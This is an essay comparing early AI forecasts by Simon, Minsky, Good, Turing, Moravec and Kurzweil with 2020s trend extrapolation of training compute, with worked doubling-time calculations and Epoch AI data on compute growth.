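# Measured trends and expert intuition in AI forecasting: do today's forecasts differ in kind from those of the 1960s?

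## What Simon and Minsky predicted, and on what grounds

AI forecasters try to predict when machines will reach a given level of ability. The level that draws the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. Researchers have published dates for AGI, or something close to it, since the 1950s, and the early dates passed without anyone building such a machine.

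Many forecasters of the 2020s, unlike the founders of the field, extrapolate trends. They fit a curve to repeated measurements of a quantity, such as the computation used to train an AI model, and extend the curve to predict future values. To get a date for AGI, they also need a threshold, the value at which they say AGI will have arrived. Whether this method differs in kind from 1960s forecasting depends on which parts of such a forecast come from measurement and which from judgement. The comparison also requires a fair account of the older forecasts, which people mostly quote without the reasons behind them.

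### The predictions

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had prepared it with Allen Newell, his partner in some of the earliest AI programs, and it appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contained four predictions, each with a deadline of ten years:

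- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

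Simon added that in "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems people had applied their minds to. He gave no more specific date.

The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the prediction instead of ten (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The predicted theorem was still missing in 1965, two years before the deadline, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus looked for it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He traced one much-praised "new" machine proof, about the angles of an isosceles triangle, back to Pappus in about 300 AD. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to judge, because somebody has to decide which critics count and how many theories make "most".

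Simon himself judged all four predictions successful. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him for a citation to the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not score them. His verdict is defensible on the direction of events, but hardly on the dates.

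Simon's bolder and better-known prediction was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to his *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines had not met it by either date. The sentence comes from a discussion of comparative advantage, in which Simon separated what machines could technically do from what it would be profitable to have them do. He expected people to keep face-to-face service work, some kinds of problem solving, and jobs that require dealing flexibly with rough environments. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI. The context softens the economic claim, but the technical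 claim still covers any work a man can do.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was vaguer about dates. In 1961 he said machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, that deadline fell in the 1990s, when no machine came close to what he had predicted.

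The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the quotation. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. A colleague complained that Darrach had invented quotations and described robot demonstrations that never took place. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought it would take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so what he expected in 1970 remains unclear.

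### What the predictions rested on

Simon's evidence in the 1957 talk was a list of programs. One learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one composed counterpoint on a computer at the University of Illinois, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. The most important was the Logic Theorist, which he had developed with Newell and J. C. Shaw to search for proofs in formal logic. By Dreyfus's account, it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise by Whitehead and Russell. Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Two years later, he, Newell and Shaw had the General Problem Solver, which compared the present state of a problem with the goal and applied rules to reduce the difference. It could solve puzzles such as getting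 missionaries and cannibals across a river.

His argument from the list was better than its reputation. Operations research had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most executive decisions are ill-structured because the goal is vague, the essential variables are words (his example was drafting a sick-leave policy), or no practical procedure exists. People manage such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search for an answer. Simon and his colleagues believed they had the elements of a theory of how heuristics work, and the Logic Theorist showed that a computer could run them. If people solve problems with heuristics, and computers can run heuristics, then getting from proving theorems to drafting policies requires only finding more heuristics and writing them down. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote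 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power that their predictions about theorems and music required.

That argument offers a mechanism, which many fitted curves do not, but it gives no rate. Simon cited "the speed with which research in this field is progressing" but gave no figure. Calculating a speed requires at least two measurements of the same thing at different times, and nobody was taking them. Chess results could have provided a crude series, and Dreyfus compiled them. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. In October 1960 the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves judged all three programs to play at about the same mediocre level. A handful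 of games by three teams' programs is weak evidence, but a forecaster who had plotted the results would have found a flat trend.

Minsky came closest to a claim about a trend. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that the IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, was solving problems "an order of magnitude more difficult" than two or three years earlier. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but he named no scale on which one problem could be ten times as hard as another.

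### The first-step objection

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, identified the weakness in this kind of reasoning in 1960, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes at length. Translation research had progressed quickly in its first year, and many of the researchers felt that a working system was close. They had solved a large number of problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Because researchers solve problems roughly in order of ease, a team that has solved ninety problems out of a hundred in one year can't infer from that whether the last ten will take another month or another fifty years.

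Dreyfus found the same sequence in game playing and problem solving: early success, then unexpected difficulty. He wrote that pattern recognition had had no simple early successes. By 1965 five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation without getting a high-quality system. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the moon. By 1982 a writer in *Fortune* was calling this mistake the "first-step fallacy".

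The optimists Feigenbaum and Feldman replied that intelligence was a continuum, with current programs at the low end, and that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle along it. Paul Armer of RAND allowed that machines might have an upper limit but saw no sign that the machines of the day were close to it. Dreyfus denied that intelligence was a continuum. He argued that a good chess player first notices that some region of the board looks promising and only then counts out moves, and that no known heuristic could do the first step. Because every heuristic either threw away good moves or left the machine with a rapidly growing number of positions to examine, he concluded that machines were near their limit.

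In a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert challenged the talk of stagnation by asking, "How is progress measured?" He objected that Dreyfus kept asking whether computers can play chess, when he should have asked how well they play and on how large a machine. He also accused Dreyfus of judging all possible computers by the puny ones of the first decade. Papert mentioned, with some pleasure, that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press.

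Papert's question counts against Simon as much as against Dreyfus, since neither had a scale. It does not undermine Bar-Hillel's objection, because he made no claim about where the limit of machines lies, only that early successes do not measure the remaining distance. Dreyfus went further and forecast, also without a measurement, that the distance was great and the barrier close. Chess programs eventually went far past the place where he had put the barrier. Even so, Muehlhauser concludes that Dreyfus's criticisms of the methods of the 1960s were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Bar-Hillel also passed on a mistaken forecast. In 1959 he repeated an estimate that a reliable machine for reading print was five years away, which Dreyfus listed among the failures.

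### Researchers who expected a longer wait

Other researchers were more cautious than Simon and Minsky. When Minsky bet in 1961 that the IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that if machines ever became smarter than people, it would be "a long way in the future".

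The only survey from the period supports the same conclusion. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer at 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. The sample was small (Grace counts 63 respondents, Muehlhauser 67), and there seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years likely may have had to round up to 50.

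By 1972 researchers had also had fifteen years to become disappointed, so the survey cannot show what they would have said in 1957. It does show that AI researchers do not always say "twenty years". Grace adds that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers, and Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications contained no forecast at all. The famous predictions come from the few people who published one. Michie's respondents still did badly on timing where their answers can be tested. The twenty-year answers had failed by 1992, and the fifty-year answers had failed by 2022.

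### Inside view, outside view and trend extrapolation

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the inside view and the outside view helps to sort these arguments. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case at hand, such as what already exists and which steps seem to remain. One who takes the outside view asks how similar cases turned out. In a 1993 paper, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave the example of a team Kahneman joined in the 1970s to write a school curriculum. The members estimated that they would finish in eighteen to thirty months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that perhaps 40% of comparable teams had never finished. The rest had needed seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

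Simon took an inside view, judging what was left to do by looking at his programs and his theory. Dreyfus relied partly on an outside view. He grouped translation, chess and theorem proving together and expected the next case to go like the others.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort methods of prediction into six types: causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. A forecaster using a causal model knows what drives the outcome and calculates the result. A forecaster using a non-causal model extends a pattern without knowing what produces it, for example by extrapolating Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Arguing that AI must improve exponentially because transistors, disks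 and networks all did is an outside view in their scheme, because it groups AI with other technologies. They remark that people who argue this way rarely justify the grouping. Simon's predictions belong mainly under expert judgement. *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog version of part of the same work, classifies Dreyfus's critique as outside view, non-expert judgement and philosophical argument.

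The sorting does not show whose predictions will be right. Armstrong and colleagues observe that the AI founders' early plans, written for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, should by every reasonable measure have been more reliable than the predictions of an outsider like Dreyfus, but turned out to be less reliable.

Most of the trends in question are exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time *T* is the time that it takes to double. Starting from a value *N*₀, after a time *t* it stands at

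*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis rises by equal factors instead of equal amounts, so it is easy to extend with a ruler. If a quantity starts at *N*₀ and doubles every *T* years, it reaches a threshold *L* after *T* × log₂(*L*/*N*₀) years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if the doubling time is one year and five if it is six months. If the forecaster sets the threshold ten times too low, correcting it adds about 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years in the first case and twenty months in the second. When growth is fast, even a large error in the threshold therefore changes the predicted date by little, but the forecast can still fail if it tracks the wrong quantity or the trend stops.

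In 1963, Shannon wrote that people tend to extrapolate along a straight line when technology grows exponentially, so their forecasts are often too cautious. But he also wrote that because people forecast from past trends, they predict faster trains and fail to foresee the airplane.

Trend extrapolation resembles the outside view in that its data do not depend on the forecaster's feeling for the subject. But the data usually come from the history of the thing being forecast, whereas Kahneman's curriculum expert looked at other teams. Someone also has to choose the series, its starting year and the shape of the curve, often with a theory of AI in mind, which reintroduces the inside view. In a 2021 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched "outside view" to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts, suspicion of strange-sounding claims and much else,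 and that the original method's good record had given all of these undeserved prestige. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method actually used. That advice seems sound here, because evidence that comparison with similar projects improves estimates for a curriculum does not show that a curve through ten years of AI data will hold for another ten.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that non-causal models are also hard to test, because the forecaster assumes a pattern will continue without explaining why. They suggest asking whether the pattern would still have appeared if history had gone somewhat differently. They think Moore's law would have, provided that technological civilisation, and perhaps a free market, had survived. The economist Robin Hanson projected the next great transformation of human society from the dates of earlier ones. His projection does less well on this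 test, because a different climate or a Europe with little coal could have changed those dates considerably.

### Four questions to ask of a forecast

Simon's forecast did not contain a measured quantity. Some writers of the same decades did extrapolate computing power toward estimates of the brain's, so the use of measured trends in forecasts did not begin in the 2020s.

A forecast based on a measured quantity can also be judged by whether its method provides an estimate of error. The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts show why it matters how a range was produced, not only whether one is given. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. He guessed these ranges just as he guessed the dates.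 A fitted curve does better because another person can recompute a range from the scatter of past points around it, though that range assumes the trend will continue.

A forecast should also be testable before its deadline. Dreyfus compared Simon's predictions with the state of the field in 1965 but had to concede that it was too early for a definitive test, since a believer could have defended them until November 1967. A curve gives a value for every year, so a ten-year forecast based on one can be visibly wrong in its second year.

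Last, a prediction's endpoint can be measured or judged. Among the early predictions, chess seems to have the clearest endpoint, since anyone can see who won a match, but what a win would mean was a matter of judgement. According to a history by Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes, some of the first AI researchers believed that getting to the essence of great chess playing would mean getting to the core of human intellect. The machine that won the match in 1997 could do almost nothing except play chess.

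## Forecasts from computer hardware, 1950 to 2005

Some of Simon's contemporaries estimated how much memory or speed a thinking machine would need and when computers would have it. Such a forecast can fail because computers don't reach that memory or speed by the predicted date, or because they reach it and still can't do what a person does.

### Memory, neurons and "surprise-free" trends

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play it so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He expected engineers to supply the storage without much trouble and thought programming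 was the main problem. He estimated that sixty people working at Turing's pace of a thousand digits of program a day might finish the job in fifty years.

Computers reached the storage Turing had predicted ahead of schedule. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that supercomputers had a billion bytes of memory by 1990, eight times Turing's figure. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in *Turing's Prophecy* (1995) that memory had improved about 100 million times for the same cost since 1948. The ability Turing predicted took longer than he expected. Before the deadline, in a text credited to Kurzweil Technologies, Kurzweil wrote that Turing's prediction would almost certainly fail, and gave 2020 to 2070 instead. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, reached roughly Turing's standard in the 2020s, using far more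 memory than he had guessed a machine would need.

I. J. Good, who made several guesses about dates in the 1960s, also considered how many neurons a machine might need to match the brain. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that by 1978 machines would be able to design better machines, setting off an explosive development in science. He expected these machines to be expensive because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches that receive signals. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he estimated that a simulated brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before 2000.

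Good could not have calculated either date from these numbers, because he had a neuron count and a guessed price but no record of how the price was changing. He did make one checkable hardware forecast, that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. Processors reached that speed only around 2000. Soon afterward, heat stopped designers from going much beyond three billion (Denning, 2017).

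Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research group, openly extrapolated trends in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They expected the basic trends of Western society to continue for at least another thirty-three years, though some might level off after that. They called a projection from current trends "surprise-free", but acknowledged that it could be the most likely of a thousand possible futures and still be improbable, because several decades will almost certainly contain a surprise.

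The book also listed a hundred innovations as very likely by 2000. The expert panel in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) judged fewer than half of them correct overall, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) infers from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener gave each item a probability above 83%. If so, they were badly overconfident in general but about right on computing. They put "true" artificial intelligence on a second list of less likely developments, on which they would bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". That covers any probability from 17% to 83%, so the absence of true AI in 2000 hardly counts against them.

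### Moravec's calculation

Moravec added a price series, which Turing and Good had lacked. His history of his forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), begins in the early 1970s, when he was working on computer vision and found his laboratory's mainframe hopelessly slow. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits and estimated that the brain did about a trillion operations per second, while AI researchers' computers did a million. In 1974 he plotted the price of a transistor, which had fallen a hundredfold per decade, from $100 in 1950 to a cent in 1970. He thought that an Apollo-scale effort could wire together a million of the new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. He developed the argument in a 1976 essay on the role of raw power in intelligence.

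The 1998 version is more careful. It measures speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and has four steps.

1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Doing the retina's job therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
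2. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much work per unit of volume, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.
3. Machines with humanlike performance make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which Moravec took to mean a "brain" for about $1,000.
4. The computing that a given sum buys had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec charted what $1,000 had bought since 1900, extended the curve, and concluded that it would buy 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

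Around 1998 a cheap computer did about 500 MIPS, so the target of 100 million MIPS was 200,000 times away, or 17.6 doublings. The forecast date depends on the doubling time and on how the estimate for the retina is scaled up to the whole brain. Moravec scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By his figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would give a target of only one million MIPS.

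| Doubling time | Target scaled by volume (100 million MIPS) | Target scaled by neuron count (1 million MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2009 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2014 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2020 |

Moravec's forecast of the "2020s" matches a doubling time of 18 months, which is slower growth than in the latest data on his chart. No measurement settled whether to use volume or neurons, and that choice changes the date by seven to thirteen years.

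Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When it beat Kasparov, Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, which would have taken a general-purpose computer about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured what share of the brain a grandmaster uses for chess. If the brain's true figure were ten times lower, the share would have been a third, which would have sounded plausible too.

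Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec moved his date back about forty years, from the mid-1980s to the 2020s, because he changed his target while the price trend held steady. He had first imagined a government spending billions of dollars. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, assumed a $10,000 computer, and by 1998 he was assuming a $1,000 one. Over the same period, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from one trillion operations per second to ten trillion and then to 100 trillion. Lowering the budget from three billion dollars to a thousand while raising the requirement a hundredfold meant that the target required 300 million times as much computing power per dollar. At the hundredfold fall in price per decade that he had plotted in 1974, that takes 42 years, which accounts for the whole delay.

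### Kurzweil's steeper curve

Kurzweil used the same method but assumed a higher figure for the brain's computing power and faster growth in hardware. According to the jacket of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020, with "human attributes not far behind". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023, the earliest date that *Timeline of AI timelines* records for him.

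Kurzweil's target was 200 times higher than Moravec's, but he predicted it would be reached in the same decade because he expected faster growth. Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998, his target is about 25 doublings away, which gives 2023 if computing doubles every year. Kurzweil argued that doubling times were themselves shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to one at its end, and he shared Shannon's view of straight-line forecasts. His agreement with Moravec is weaker evidence than it looks, because the source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, includes Moravec's data. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil allowed extra time for software and predicted that a machine would pass Turing's test in 2029.

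### How well the hardware curves held

The trend lasted for the fastest machines. Denning reports that their performance grew by twelve orders of magnitude from 1965 to 2015, doubling about every 1.3 years, even though clock speeds stalled partway through.

*Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) gives as its example of a new consumer computer an Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and did a little over 500 MIPS. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 4090, for $1,599 with a peak of about 83 trillion arithmetic operations per second. On this rough comparison, the speed available for about $1,600 doubled some 17 times in 23 years, or once every 16 months. This overstates the improvement, because the card's price excludes the computer it needs, and the card reaches its peak only on work that it can split into many parallel pieces.

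Even so, the card came within a factor of two of Moravec's target at his price, eight years before 2030. It was still several hundred times short of Kurzweil's target for 2023. Neural networks can use faster, less precise arithmetic, which narrows that gap but does not close it. Moravec's hardware forecast was good for one made 25 years ahead. Kurzweil's was too optimistic because doubling times stopped shrinking.

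The forecasts about ability are harder to score. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, well after his date for the hardware. Neither that forecast nor Kurzweil's for 2029 is due yet. Language models that can do a good deal of intellectual work appeared at about the same time as the hardware Moravec predicted. But their developers trained them on thousands of processors, and no $1,000 computer gives a robot the physical skill of a person.

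### Hardware without software

One objection to these forecasts is that a fast computer does nothing without the right program. John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, held that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, trends in computer prices could not predict when human-level AI would arrive. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* considers the possibility that researchers find the missing "secret sauce" only after hardware has become cheap and plentiful. In that case, the date forecast from hardware is too early, but progress after the discovery could be very sudden.

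Moravec argued that forty years of disappointing AI had not tested whether more computing would help. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding shrank, more groups shared it, and researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Computer chess was the main exception. Manufacturers lent their best machines for publicity, and chess programs went from atrocious to world champion. Moravec credited this to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences searched. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

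Moravec also compared the computing power robots needed for different vision tasks. Following a white line took 1 MIPS, tracking complex grey patches took 10, following a road took 100, and getting a coarse sense of three-dimensional space took 1,000. This is better evidence than the retina calculation because it is based on what machines did at each level of power. But it covers only one skill, and Moravec admitted that the data ran out at about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of the power he thought was needed to match the human brain.

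Later events support much of his reply. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its training method dated from the 1980s, but graphics processors made it practical for a network of that size. The large language models that followed needed far more computing, but they also needed a new network design, the transformer of 2017, so McCarthy was not entirely wrong. The need for large amounts of computing in deep learning does not show that computing is enough to reproduce everything a person can do.

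Deep learning also showed the importance of a factor that earlier hardware forecasts had left out, the computing needed for training. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but much of the expense of a modern system goes into training it. Moravec partly foresaw this. He expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers and then copy the results. But he left training out when estimating his date, and he assumed that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of humans were available cheaply. AI companies later spent far more than that on training because they could sell copies of the result. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast of 2020 was based on the computing needed to train a brain rather than to run one.

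Forecasters therefore used measurement as well as intuition long before the 2020s. Turing named a measurable quantity seven years before Simon's banquet address, Kahn and Wiener projected trends in 1967, and Moravec had a price curve by 1974. Their forecasts of computing itself were often good. They made larger errors in judging how much computing a mind requires, who would pay for it, and how long the software would take. A forecaster today who extends a curve of computing power until it reaches an estimate of the brain's is using Moravec's method with more data points. Moravec had only a few vision programs as evidence of what machines could do, and a better kind of method would need a long and broad record of their abilities at each level of computing power.

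## Growth in training compute and what limits it

Moravec plotted how much computing a dollar buys. Forecasters of the 2020s more often plot training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, counted as floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer uses to train one model. Training compute also rises when the developer spends more money. Their series covers far more machines than Moravec's did, but its continued growth depends on how much companies will spend and what their suppliers can build.

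### Estimating the compute behind a model

Some developers publish the amount of compute used to train their models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates it for the rest, using the methods described in its *Estimation*.

The preferred method is to count operations. A language model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with *N* parameters that reads *D* tokens in training, counting repeats, the total is

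*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Epoch counts about 310 million operations per token in the prediction step of the original 2017 transformer. Training used three times that per token over 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total.

When a developer keeps the design secret, researchers can start from the hardware instead:

*C* = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

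Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs because chips wait for memory and for one another. OpenAI disclosed that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At the V100's peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using these estimates to show that compute raises scores would be circular, and Epoch tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

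Epoch labels each of its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, with 90% confidence. Its figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Such errors matter less in a series that grows fivefold a year, because a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth and a factor of 10 about seventeen. Random errors also tend to cancel when someone fits a line through many models, but an error that grows over time would not, and that is a real risk as developers disclose less.

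### One series, several slopes

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, made the series famous. They found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Their data covered fifteen systems. According to an early version of the post, quoted by the forecasting project AI Impacts, the results had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for their time and come with enough information for an estimate.

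In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 systems and found slower growth than OpenAI had. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. These models at first used at least a hundred times as much compute as the others, and their compute then doubled every 9.9 months. The analyst Alex Lyzhov had argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues thought that he and OpenAI had both fitted a single trend to data that contained two.

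They said they had decided intuitively which models were large-scale, and had then found a statistical threshold to justify the decision. The large-scale group had only sixteen models, so its slower growth might have been noise.

According to Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI*, the training compute of language models that ranked among the five largest at release has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Extrapolations depend heavily on which models are included.

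| Series | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth if extended for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 200,000× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | about 1,500× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | about 70× |
| Epoch AI, top-five language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× | about 3,100× |

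The series has few recent data points. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 after using about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of fivefold a year would put the record at almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute, and public estimates for those models are no better than guesses. The figure of fivefold a year since 2020 is therefore an extrapolation for the period after about 2025.

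By 2025 the largest models were also no longer reliably the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI made a better model with less compute. Developers used to put about a hundred times as much compute into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as into the post-training that follows. In late 2024 they found ways to improve models with additional post-training, producing "reasoning" models, and could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI applied this method to a smaller model to make GPT-5. By contrast, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch expected training runs to start growing again, because post-training was expanding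 so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total compute.

A company's total computing power is easier to track than its individual training runs. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into a fourfold rise in computing power each year. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and final training runs take only a small share of the rest. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Most research compute goes to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never release.

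### More chips, longer runs, more money

Epoch AI has split the growth in compute per training run since 2018 into three factors. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, the chips were 1.41 times as fast, and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6 times a year. The same study measured growth of 4.2 times a year, and the two figures differ because Epoch does not know all three factors for every model. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

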